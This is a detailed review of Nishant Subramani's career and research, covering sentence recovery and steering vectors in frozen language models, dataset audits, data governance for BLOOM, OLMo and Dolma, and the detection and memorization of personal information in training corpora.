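# Nishant Subramani: career and research, from the Allen Institute for AI to Carnegie Mellon

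## Education and first research, 2013 to 2019

Nishant Subramani is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute, where Mona Diab advises him. He studies the internals of language models, the systems that write chatbots' text, and states on his homepage that he aims to build language technology that is easier to control and trust. He co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the term "steering vector". The research behind it began when he was a master's student in New York.

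According to Subramani's CV, he attended Northwestern University from September 2013 to June 2017 and earned a B.A./M.S. in Statistics/Computer Science. He did research under the computer scientist Doug Downey from July 2014 to March 2015 and again from March 2016 until he graduated. Much of that work concerned neural networks and language. He combined several language models to improve scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of test sentences, and tried feeding known analogies into word2vec, Google's method for turning words into lists of numbers. His first listed publication, a 2015 article in Northwestern's undergraduate research journal, is about predicting which children have unmet health care needs.

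Subramani held several short research posts between his two stretches with Downey. He was a research assistant at Stanford under Olivier Gevaert from June 2015 to January 2016, looking for a genetic basis for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. He also did two semester projects at ETH Zurich from September 2015 to January 2016, one under Manfred Claassen on a method for tracing the boundary of a cloud of points in many dimensions, and one under the statistician Marloes Maathuis on causal graphs. From January to March 2016 he worked with Yuan Luo at Northwestern's Feinberg School of Medicine, predicting which intensive-care patients would return within 30 days.

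From March to August 2017, he was an intern at Salesforce Research under Richard Socher, where he built a single system for several language tasks and tested whether a particular kind of pretraining helped with summarization and question answering. He then studied at New York University's Courant Institute from September 2017 to May 2019, earning an M.S. in Computer Science (Deep Learning & NLP). His research advisers were Kyunghyun Cho and Sam Bowman. He also helped teach the graduate course on natural language understanding and, for some months, taught deep learning to the data scientists at the company Talkspace.

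### Listing every causal graph that fits the data

The Zurich project with Maathuis became Subramani's first line of published research. He extended the method at Northwestern, presented it with Downey as a student abstract at AAAI in 2017, and presented a version under his own name at an ICML workshop in 2018.

Different causal relationships can produce the same patterns in data. If two variables rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something unobserved may cause both. Subramani (2016), in *PAG2ADMG*, gives the example of a physician whose records link a symptom to a higher death rate. Existing methods would give her one causal graph, with no guarantee that it is correct. She might prefer to see all the candidates and rule out those that make no medical sense.

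The algorithm takes a partial ancestral graph, which summarizes a set of causal graphs that imply the same independences among the variables. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead or a tail if every graph in the set has that mark there, and a circle if they differ. The algorithm lists the individual graphs in the set as "acyclic directed mixed graphs", which can show both direct causes and hidden common causes but contain no causal loops. It replaces each edge of the summary with the kinds of edge it could stand for and forms every combination. It discards combinations with loops, then computes the summary of each remaining graph and keeps the graph only if that summary matches the input.

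The algorithm considers far fewer graphs than brute force would. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair can stand in six possible relations, which allows 46,656 graphs. In two four-variable examples, the algorithm had to consider only 32 and 16 candidates, and nine survived in each case. These counts don't measure running time, and Subramani left tests on real-world problems for later.

The claim that the list is complete also has a problem, because it depends on a theorem that all graphs in a family connect the same pairs of variables. One of the paper's examples is a graph with two unconnected variables that remain dependent whatever else one holds fixed. Adding an edge between them changes none of the independences, so the graphs with and without the edge seem to belong to the same family, which would contradict the theorem.

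### Can a frozen model reproduce any sentence?

Understanding the work at New York University requires a few terms. A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. As it does this, it computes hidden states, which are vectors, or fixed-length lists of numbers, that record what it has processed so far. Two vectors of equal length can be added number by number. The model stores what it learned in training separately, in its parameters. In a frozen model, these parameters stay fixed during an experiment, so any change in the output must come from what researchers feed into the model or add to its hidden states.

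By 2018 researchers were using pretrained language models such as ELMo and BERT as encoders, which turn a sentence into vectors that another program can use, for instance to classify it. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether one model could do the reverse, serving as a general-purpose decoder that turns vectors into sentences for any task. Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, later used Kurdish-to-English translation to explain why such a decoder would be useful. Too few parallel texts exist for that pair to train a whole translation system, but with a universal English decoder, researchers would only have to train the Kurdish encoder.

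That plan requires the right vector to exist for each input and an encoder that can produce it. The 2019 study examined only existence, meaning whether, for any given sentence, there is a vector that makes a frozen model write exactly that sentence.

The models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design for language modelling before transformers displaced it. An LSTM is recurrent: it reads one token at a time and computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current token. In symbols, h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), where x_t is the token at step t, h_t is the hidden state after reading it, and f is the trained network. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on his own research, writes the 2019 intervention in simplified form as

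h_t = f(h_{t-1} + z, x_t)

The only new thing is z, a vector that belongs to one sentence and stays the same at every step. In an LSTM, z is also added to the cell state, a second list of numbers that the model carries. Adding z only at the start would have been simpler, but its influence could fade as the model processed more tokens. A single z also puts all sentences in the same space because its length is fixed, whereas a sentence has one hidden state per token, so longer sentences have longer descriptions.

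For each target sentence, the researchers look for the z under which the frozen model gives the sentence the highest probability. They maximize the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t-1}, z) over all the tokens, where each term is the log-probability of the correct token given z and the correct tokens before it. They start from some z, compute how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the sum, move z to increase the sum, and repeat. This is the same procedure used in ordinary training, except that it adjusts only z instead of the model's parameters.

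A high score in this search does not prove that the model will write the sentence, because during the search it always sees the correct preceding tokens. In the test, it gets only z and a start marker and must continue from its own output, so one early mistake can lead to errors in everything after it. Subramani and his coauthors decoded with beam search, keeping the five most probable partial sentences at each step instead of only one. They compared the result with the original mainly by token-level exact match, the share of tokens that are correct.

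They trained three two-layer models, with 256, 512 and 1,024 units per layer, on 50 million sentences from Gigaword, a collection of English news text. The vocabulary had 20,234 tokens. For the recovery test, they sampled 100 Gigaword sentences the models had not trained on. They also took 50 sentences from a translation dataset to see whether the method worked outside news.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho report that the largest model, with a z of 4,096 numbers, recovered sentences with a token-level exact match of 99.0 percent, or about one wrong token in a hundred. Recovery was worse in the smaller models and for longer sentences. Larger models also seemed to need fewer numbers in z for the same accuracy. One referee at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found this trend convincing even though it rests on three model sizes.

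In the NeurIPS reviews of *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019), the same referee objected that sentences from the training distribution are hardly "arbitrary" and that English was standing in for all languages. Subramani and his coauthors responded with results on the 50 sentences from outside the news, and the referee raised the score. The objection about English still holds, since every model and test sentence was in English. Another referee suspected that the beam search had been given the true length of each sentence, which would inflate the results, but continued to recommend acceptance after seeing further beam-search experiments.

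### Storage or language?

A vector of 4,096 numbers is large enough that z might simply store the sentence, as a compressed file would, without relying on the model's knowledge of English. In the retrospective, Subramani calls this possibility a "naive compressor". To test it, the authors built strings by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then searched for a z for each string. Knowledge of English doesn't help the model predict the next token of such a string, so whatever it gets right must come from z.

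The largest model also reproduced these strings when they were short enough. Subramani, Bowman and Cho found that recovery falls off past 25 tokens, while Subramani puts the limit of nearly perfect recovery at 28. If z can make the model produce 25 tokens of nonsense, then perfect recovery of a 20-word news sentence is no evidence that z draws on anything the model knows about language. One token out of 20,234 takes about 14 bits to specify, so 28 random tokens take roughly 400 bits. At 32 bits per number, z can hold more than 130,000 bits, so the difficulty is not capacity but finding a z that the frozen network will decode correctly.

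The authors nevertheless read the experiment as evidence against pure memorization, because real sentences, even those from outside the news, were much easier to recover than random strings of the same length. The referee who had objected to "arbitrary" read the comparison the same way, as showing that the method can recover arbitrary sentences but not arbitrary strings. Subramani and Suresh later repeated the test on GPT-2, a transformer model from OpenAI, and found that the error on gibberish was five times the error on real text. They concluded that the vectors memorize but also use the model.

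That conclusion seems right but limited. The gap appears in the longer sequences. The model reproduces short sequences of both kinds almost perfectly, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. Even where the gap is clear, it could arise because the model predicts much of an ordinary sentence unaided, leaving z to supply only the parts the model would not predict. Such a z does use the model's knowledge, but this doesn't show that similar sentences get similar vectors, or that moving a sentence's vector in some direction could change its tone. Subramani acknowledges this, writing that there was "no guarantee" that the space of vectors was useful for anything further, a question the 2022 paper took up.

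The more immediate obstacle was speed. Every sentence needs its own search, with many passes through the model, and the search space has many local peaks where a simple method gets stuck. Adam, the standard optimizer in deep learning, had trained these models but failed at this search. It scored below 1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a text matches a reference, even for sentences of fewer than ten words. Subramani and his coauthors had to use nonlinear conjugate gradient, an older technique that uses previous search directions to choose each new one. It found good vectors, but Subramani recalls that it was very slow and at the time hard to run on GPUs, the chips that make deep learning fast, and he says this reduced adoption. The method was fast enough for the few hundred searches needed to show that such vectors exist, but training an encoder for the Kurdish translator would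 probably have required finding a vector for each of many thousands of sentences.

The NeurIPS area chair, summing up the reviews, wrote that the paper did not deliver a usable pretrained decoder but answered a question that anyone trying to build one would ask first, whether one can "steer" a pretrained model into producing a given sequence. This use of "steer" came three years before the term "steering vector". A referee also asked how the approach would apply to attention-based models such as GPT. In 2020 Subramani and Suresh tried it on GPT-2, adding the vector at every layer, and found that the Adam optimizer was enough. Vectors of 768 numbers, about a fifth of the earlier size, recovered sentences of up to 100 words with an average BLEU above 98. The architecture, the training data and the places where the vector was added all changed between the two studies, so the comparison does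 not show which change made the search easy.

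## Industry, the Allen Institute and steering vectors, 2019 to 2023

After his master's degree, Subramani worked at Intel and two other companies before joining the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The steering project began before he joined the institute. In the retrospective, he dates its start to two months before OpenAI released GPT-3, which means spring 2020. He was then starting a job at Scale AI that was mostly about other things.

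From July 2019 to January 2020, Subramani worked on detecting synthetic voices at AI Foundation in San Francisco, his first employer. In *Learning Efficient Representations for Fake Speech Detection*, Subramani and Rao (2020) trained small neural networks to separate real recordings from fake ones. Their best network has under 50,000 parameters and reached a macro F1 of 97.61 out of 100, a score that counts both classes equally even though about 90 percent of the clips were fake. The figure is probably a little optimistic because they had no access to the official test set and reported results on the validation set, which they also used to decide when to stop training. They found that a detector trained on older fakes could adapt to a new voice generator with as little as 6.25 percent of the examples needed to train one from scratch.

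According to his CV, Subramani led machine-learning research on language at Scale AI from April to December 2020. In *A Survey of Deep Learning Approaches for OCR and Document Understanding* (2020), Subramani, Matton and colleagues reviewed how software reads English-language invoices, contracts and résumés. They concluded that a complete system needs one model to divide the page into regions, one to transcribe the text and one to extract the facts.

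The other Scale project was a set of unaltered photographs that object detectors misidentify. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 of them in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, including a photo of a shark that a detector labels as an airplane. The average precision of EfficientDet-D7, a leading detector, fell from 53.4 on a standard benchmark to 13.6 on these images. Much of that drop occurred because the researchers chose images on which this detector had made confident mistakes. But other detectors also did badly, and Faster R-CNN, an older design, lost 36 percent of its score.

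From January to June 2021, Subramani was a predoctoral resident at Intel's Intelligent Systems Lab under Vladlen Koltun. He developed methods for analyzing and controlling large pretrained language models, but his CV links no publication to the post.

### The Allen Institute

Subramani was a Predoctoral Young Investigator at the Allen Institute from June 2021 to October 2023, advised by Matthew Peters, the first author of the ELMo paper. According to Ai2's page *Predoctoral Young Investigators program*, the post lasts one to three years and is for people who plan to start a PhD soon. They do research with the institute's staff, have no teaching or grant-writing duties and get help with their applications. Subramani completed the program in 2023 and went on to Carnegie Mellon, according to the same page. His CV gives August as the start of his PhD, so it overlapped with the Ai2 post by a couple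 of months.

Subramani and Alexis Ross, another investigator in the program, hosted the first episode of the *PhD Application Series* (2021) on the podcast NLP Highlights, interviewing a professor and a doctoral student about statements of purpose and recommendation letters. They also hosted the third episode, on interviews and choosing between offers.

An older profile in AI2's *Allen AI Predoctoral Young Investigators* lists eight papers from his time there, along with work on the OLMo language model. Several of the papers concern training data and open models. Another came from his work with Doug Downey, his adviser at Northwestern, who was by then also at the Allen Institute. Subramani had started working with Downey's group in October 2020, so this project also began before his predoctoral post.

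In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) study summaries that contain information missing from the source text, and trace the problem to training data. News datasets often use an article's opening line or headline as its "summary", and that line may contain details missing from the rest of the article. In one example, the reference summary says that a football club signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer, but the article doesn't give his first name or position, or say that the transfer was free. The summarizer BART wrote that the club had signed the midfielder Scott Graham on loan. Summaries of signings nearly always give a position, and "midfielder" is a common one, so guessing scores better in training than leaving the position out.

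Their method, PINOCCHIO, changes only how the summarizer chooses its words. It runs an ordinary beam search but applies eight simple checks to each likely next token. A token passes if the model is confident about it, if it resembles the part of the source the model is attending to, or if it is a very common word. When no candidate passes, the search deletes the last token and tries another path. After too many backtracks, it stops without producing a summary.

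King and colleagues report that consistency improved by 68 percent on average. This is the relative rise in the share of summaries that human raters gave full marks for consistency, which went from 28.7 to 42.2 percent on news and from 20.9 to 39.6 percent on descriptions of scientific concepts. But PINOCCHIO also skipped about a quarter of the cases. On news, BART produced about 81 fully consistent summaries out of 282, and PINOCCHIO about 89 out of 211. If BART got all the skipped articles wrong, skipping them would by itself have raised its share to 38 percent, which is most of the gain. The evidence that PINOCCHIO writes more consistent text is stronger on the scientific concepts, where the number of fully consistent descriptions rose from about 56 to 82. Fluency fell slightly on both datasets.

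### Finding a steering vector

Subramani worked on the steering project with Nivedita Suresh of Arrive, a company that analyzes biological data for precision medicine. Their August 2020 preprint showed that a single vector could make GPT-2 reproduce a sentence. Peters joined them for the next version, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which appeared in May 2022 in the Findings of ACL, a publication of the main computational linguistics conference. In it, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) named the vectors "steering vectors" and asked whether they had uses besides reproducing sentences.

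They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update that list, each in two steps: self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. Finally, an output layer converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

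They find the steering vector for a sentence by applying the 2019 objective to frozen GPT-2, using the Adam optimizer to search for the z that maximizes the summed log-probability of the sentence's tokens. If some z gives the tokens of a three-token sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum of the logarithms is about −3.2. A z that raised the middle probability to 0.6 and left the others unchanged would be better, because the sum would rise to about −1.4. The maximum is zero, which would require every correct token to have probability 1.

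They test the result as in 2019, but with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, instead of beam search. The search therefore doesn't have to bring the loss to zero, as long as each correct token is more probable than any other.

The test set had 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. What mattered most was where in the network they added z. Subramani and colleagues report these BLEU scores:

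| Where z is added | At every step | At the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output layer | 6.7 | not reported |

Adding z near the output fails because it can only raise or lower each vocabulary token's score there, and it changes each score by roughly the same amount at every step. This can make the model favor certain words, but it can't control their order. When z is added earlier, later layers combine it with the words written so far. Subramani and colleagues similarly write that the model has little capacity left above the last layer.

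Subramani and his coauthors suggest that the embedding holds only low-level information. A reader of the appendix might doubt that this is the full explanation, because adding the steering vector z just after the first layer's feed-forward step already gives a score of 97.7.

Adding z therefore works almost anywhere in the network. The appendix also reports that adding it at both the embedding and the output gives 83.3, although adding it at either one alone fails. Neither explanation predicts this result.

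Adding z only at the first step works nearly as well as adding it at every step. The LSTMs received z repeatedly because its influence would otherwise fade. Fading is less of a problem in a transformer, which can use self-attention to access the first position whenever it generates a new token.

Many different vectors produce the same sentence. The researchers ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books, and for 63 of them, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also recovered it almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.4, so the vectors for one sentence seem to fill a region of the space.

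Subramani and colleagues also tested how well z stores real sentences with the words shuffled. These were harder to recover than ordinary sentences but easier than random tokens, so both normal words and normal word order make recovery easier. The method is a poor way to compress text, because a vector takes 1,536 bytes, while they estimate that a 128-word text takes 896.

### Similar sentences and changed sentiment

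If the vectors only stored text, there would be no reason for sentences with similar meanings to have similar vectors. The researchers tested this on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, which Mona Diab, later Subramani's PhD adviser, helped create. They found a vector for each sentence, ranked the pairs by the angle between their vectors and compared that ranking with the human one. The rank correlation was 52 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaging final hidden states gave 26 for GPT-2 and 47 for BERT.

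So the vectors reflect meaning to some extent. In the retrospective, Subramani suggests that they may be better representations than the ones the model learned. The comparison is too narrow to support this suggestion, because it used only the final hidden states, and GPT-2's final layer is specialized for predicting the next token. Sentence-BERT, a model trained to compare sentences, scored 77.

The second test was whether moving a vector in a chosen direction changes the text in a predictable way. The researchers took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a steering vector for each and averaged the two groups to get z_pos and z_neg. The difference between the averages serves as a direction from negative to positive:

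z = λ(z_pos − z_neg)

Here λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the shift is exactly the distance between the two averages. To make a positive sentence negative, they reverse the subtraction. They add the shift to the steering vector of the sentence they want to change, then let GPT-2 write from the sum. One of their examples, moving from positive to negative, goes like this:

| λ | What GPT-2 writes |
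|---|---|
| 0 | the food is fresh and the environment is good. |
| 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 | the same sentence |
| 2.0 | the food is bad. |
| 2.5 | the food was produced in the past. |

The output doesn't change at first because the shifted vector is still inside the region that produces the original sentence. The probabilities change, but the same token remains the most likely at every step. At 2.0 the sentiment flips, but the comment about the environment disappears. At 2.5 the sentence is grammatical but is no longer a negative review. Other examples fail differently. "The taste is excellent!" becomes a loop about bitter taste at 1.5, then a normal negative sentence at 2.0.

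Across the test set, Subramani and colleagues measured how often the sentiment flipped, according to a separate classifier, and how much of the original wording remained. The method did about as well as several autoencoders, models that learn to compress and reconstruct sentences, but significantly worse than systems borrowed from unsupervised translation. They call the method fully unsupervised, meaning it needs no pairs of matching positive and negative sentences. It does need sentences labeled by sentiment, though as few as ten per class gave competitive results.

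They also report good scores on StylePTB, a collection of smaller edits such as changing active sentences to passive ones. Those results are harder to interpret because they come from a strength of 0.25, and in the published Yelp examples even 0.5 usually changes nothing. The score counts words shared with the correct answer, so copying the input would score well on tasks that need only a small edit.

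### Was it the first?

In the retrospective, Subramani writes that the 2022 paper coined the term "steering vector" and was the first to show that concept steering is possible at inference time, meaning that a trained model can be steered toward a quality such as positive sentiment while it is running.

The first claim is correct for language models. The 2022 paper defines the term, while the 2020 preprint calls the same object a representation or a bias term. Engineers who work with antenna arrays had long used "steering vector" for something unrelated. In the 2022 definition, a steering vector makes a model write one exact sentence. The meaning has since widened, and researchers now mostly use the term for vectors that push a model toward a concept.

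The second claim is too broad. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri and colleagues (2019) had already steered GPT-2 toward chosen topics and sentiments without changing its parameters. Their method uses a small extra model to score how well the text fits the desired attribute, then slightly changes GPT-2's hidden states before each new token to raise that score. This is concept steering at inference time. Subramani and colleagues cite it among the successes that led them to work with hidden states. They also cite earlier work that changed style by adding offset vectors, although that work relied on autoencoders.

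The 2022 paper supports a narrower claim. Subramani and his colleagues took vectors from an ordinary frozen language model and showed that the difference between two averages of these vectors could change sentiment, with no extra scoring model during generation. They tested this only by rewriting existing sentences. For each sentence, they first searched for a steering vector, then added the sentiment shift to it. The retrospective's formula leaves out the sentence's own vector, which makes the experiment look more like present-day steering than it was.

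Present-day steering is closer to the method of Turner and colleagues (2023) than to that of the 2022 paper. They credit the paper with finding steering vectors by optimization, but their own method doesn't use it. They run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of hidden states from the other, and add the scaled difference while the model generates new text. This takes two passes through the model instead of hundreds of search steps, and it needs no target sentence. Subramani notes this difference, saying that later concept steering works directly on activations.

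### How reliable is steering?

In the 2022 examples, the strength at which the sentiment direction changed a sentence varied, though the retrospective describes the direction as flipping sentiment "reliably". A complaint about fries became "fries are good" at a strength of 0.5, while "i highly recommend this place!" did not change until 2.0. No single strength suits every sentence, because one that is enough for one sentence can ruin another. All of these results come from one small model.

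In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested steering more widely, trying three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, capture a task from a model's activations while it reads worked examples. The third, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers. Results varied greatly between models, many of which showed no improvement or got worse.

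Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors built from activation differences, which are closer to those in the sentiment experiment. They compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, which researchers could check before relying on a vector. Neither study tested vectors found by searching for an exact sentence, so they don't contradict the near-perfect recovery scores from 2022. But those scores are not evidence that steering toward a concept will work on a new model or input.

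## Work on training data and open language models

While developing steering vectors, Subramani also joined several large projects on training data for language models. Most of the resulting papers have dozens or hundreds of authors, so his contribution to each is hard to determine. His role is clearer in two studies of personal information in training data, which he led or co-led.

### An audit of 205 web corpora

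According to his CV, Subramani was a researcher from May 2020 to May 2022 with Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for African languages. He also co-organized the AfricaNLP workshop in 2021.

Developers of translation systems for smaller languages rely heavily on text that programs collect from the web and sort by language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked whether this text is usable. They took 205 corpora from five public datasets. Each corpus was one dataset's text in one language or language pair. With 51 volunteers, they read up to 100 random lines from each corpus and marked every line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In datasets of translated sentences, they also marked wrong translations.

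Fifteen of the samples had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. Much of the "Hawaiian" in the dataset mC4 is Twi, a language of Ghana. In WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from Wikipedias in different languages, about two-thirds of the pairs did not match. One English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while its Dutch "translation" names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation system trained on such pairs could learn to change facts.

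The problem was hard to see in averages weighted by how much text each language had. By that measure, 93 percent of the mC4 sample was correct, because the text in English and a few other large languages was nearly flawless. The figure was 72 percent when every language counted equally. Developers had mostly tested their data on the large languages.

The auditors deliberately chose many of the smallest corpora, so the figure of 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all languages. Some volunteers had to judge languages they did not speak. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared such judgments with those of proficient speakers on one dataset, the two agreed 79 percent of the time on whether a line was correct. That agreement is high enough to recognize a corpus full of junk, but not to distinguish one that is 50 percent correct from one that is 60 percent correct.

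Automatic cleaning worked poorly. A language classifier raised the median share of usable text in the bad corpora of one dataset from 14 to 44 percent, but it also threw out most of the good sentences, with a 77.5 percent loss in recall. Kreutzer and colleagues instead recommend that people look at a sample before they use or release a dataset.

Subramani is one of 52 authors. Nearly all the names are in reverse alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. His CV lists a talk on the audit at the ACL conference in May 2022.

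### Who should control the data behind BLOOM?

In July 2021, Subramani joined the data governance group of BigScience, a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. The workshop produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Its training corpus, ROOTS, combines 498 datasets in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, according to *BLOOM* (2022).

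Researchers usually share a dataset by putting it online for anyone to download. If someone later asks them to remove a document, they can delete it from their own copy but not from the copies other people have downloaded. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen et al., 2022) proposes instead that a network of hosts around the world hold the data and control access to it. Subramani is one of the paper's 21 authors.

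Suppose a newspaper wants to contribute its archive. It signs an agreement with a host, preferably a nearby one under similar laws. The newspaper may allow only research use. The host gives model developers access under a second agreement, which repeats the newspaper's conditions and forbids them to pass the data on. If a reader finds private information about herself in an article, she can ask the host to delete it. Developers may have to download the data again at fixed intervals so that their copies also reflect deletions. A "Data Stewardship Organization" brings the parties together and offers standard contracts, with help from lawyers and advocacy groups.

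Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement makes research harder to reproduce, because the data changes whenever a host grants a deletion request. Deleting a document also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and they write that data governance would have to reduce the risk of models memorizing personal information.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) explains that researchers have to apply for access to BigScience's full ROOTS corpus, but anyone can examine the data and send feedback through a public tool. BigScience also released a large part of the corpus, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023).

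### OLMo and Dolma

The Allen Institute made its language model OLMo and the training corpus Dolma fully open, releasing OLMo's parameters, its training data, and the code for training and evaluating it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their training data, and even developers who let people download a model, as Meta did with Llama 2, usually withhold the data. The paper *OLMo* (2024) states that the documentation is also often too thin for others to reproduce the work.

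Dolma contains three trillion tokens of English from web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released the dataset and the software they used to build it. Researchers can therefore check whether a test question was in a model's training data, or whether a passage the model generates is copied from it.

Soldaini and colleagues considered but rejected the stewardship approach. They write that no leading model had been trained on data collected that way, so a corpus built on explicit consent would not resemble the data they wanted to study. They promised tools for requesting removal, but these cannot remove data from copies that people have already downloaded, which is the problem Jernite and colleagues had set out to solve. Subramani co-wrote both papers.

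Subramani's homepage lists OLMo as a Best Paper and Dolma as a Best Resource Paper at ACL 2024, while his CV lists both as "Best Paper" awards. According to his homepage, OLMo has 43 authors and Dolma has 36. AI2 credits him with contributing to OLMo's data and evaluation teams. His CV also lists a 2023 workshop abstract on Catwalk, a tool for evaluating language models, which he wrote with several members of the OLMo team.

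### Personal information in C4 and the Pile

Publishing a training corpus also publishes any personal information in it. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023), Subramani, Sasha Luccioni, Jesse Dodge and Margaret Mitchell tried to find out how much of this information there is. Subramani and Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, contributed equally.

Countries define personal information differently, so they drew on several definitions to create their own classification:

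| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-centered | Characteristics a person has at birth | Nationality |
| Society-centered | Statuses that develop during life | Immunization status |
| Social-based | Membership of a group | Student at a particular university |
| Character-based | Strings of letters and numbers that point to a person | Email address, credit card number |
| Records-based | Documents that are not generally available | Health record |
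| Situation-based | Details of a particular time or place | GPS location |

They also define four levels of risk. Information is low-risk if it applies to a large group, and medium-risk if it applies to a small group but reveals nothing sensitive. It is high-risk if it identifies one person, or reveals something sensitive about a small group. It is extreme-risk if it identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them.

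Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Subramani and colleagues cite privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that gender, birth date and postal code are enough to identify 87 percent of people in the United States.

The case study mainly covers character-based information, because this information is risky and follows fixed formats that a program can look for. Subramani and his coauthors searched two English corpora, C4 and the Pile, which together have about 575 million documents. They used two detectors, Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models, and a set of regular expressions, which are search patterns. A regular expression for email addresses, for example, might look for some characters, an @ sign, more characters and a dot.

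The four authors checked the results for C4 themselves, because hiring annotators would have exposed the information to more people. They began with the 100 documents that had the most detections. Thirty-one were long lists of cell phone numbers with their owners' names, and eight were US voter records with names and addresses. Many of the rest were false alarms, such as lists of product numbers.

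They then took 200 random detections of each type from each detector and counted how many were real and correctly labeled:

| Type | Presidio | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| International bank account number | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| Name | 52.0% | not tested |
| IP address | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US bank account number | 0.5% | not tested |
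| US Social Security number | 0% | 0% |

Many of the errors have simple causes. Presidio often labeled a single colon as an IP address. The patterns for international bank account numbers did not verify the check digits, which a bank calculates from the rest of the number, so they also matched book numbers and article IDs. Patterns work well for email addresses because few other things look like one, but a nine-digit number can be many different things.

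None of the 200 detections checked was a real Social Security number, but C4 may still contain some. The authors came across a page that listed the numbers of dead people. Finding none in 200 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or some 35,000 real numbers among Presidio's 2.35 million detections.

Presidio's counts for the types it detects well suggest that C4 contains about 19 million phone numbers and 9 million email addresses. The real totals could be higher, because nobody knows how many items both detectors missed. Subramani and colleagues did not check the Pile by hand.

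In their 2023 study, Subramani and his colleagues recommend that dataset creators run at least a tool like Presidio, check a sample manually and let people opt in to having their data collected. Presidio is too slow for a corpus the size of Dolma, so Soldaini and colleagues, following that study, used regular expressions to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They replaced each one with a placeholder, or removed the whole document if it contained more than five.

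Dolma's filter for personal information made replacements in only 0.02 percent of its web documents, or one in 5,000. This is surprisingly low, since the estimate for C4 is equivalent to one email address for every 40 documents. Addresses cluster on certain pages, and Dolma's other filters may have removed many of those pages first, but the personal information filter may also have missed many addresses.

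### Does a model repeat what it has read?

Personal information in a training corpus is a bigger problem if models can reproduce it. Subramani studied this at Carnegie Mellon with Kshitish Ghate, a master's student he mentored, and his adviser Mona Diab. They presented an early version of the work at a workshop in 2024, and the full paper appeared in the Findings of EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, in 2026.

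Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) cite the steering work as showing that models can generate exact sequences in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. However, steering would be a poor test of whether a model has memorized an email address, because the vector may store the address. Subramani and his colleagues instead gave the model only the text that came before the address in the original document, up to 80 tokens, and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the model wrote the complete address without an error, they counted the address as "parroted".

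They first needed a set of real items. They improved on existing regular expressions and added rules, for example to discard a supposed phone number if its area code does not exist or if a word such as "isbn" or "patent" comes just before it. They ran their detectors and an older set on the Pile, checked 1,750 detections by hand and found 483 real items with their own detectors. They then tested six models from Pythia, a family of research models that learned from the Pile. Converted from percentages into counts, the results are:

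| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 66 |

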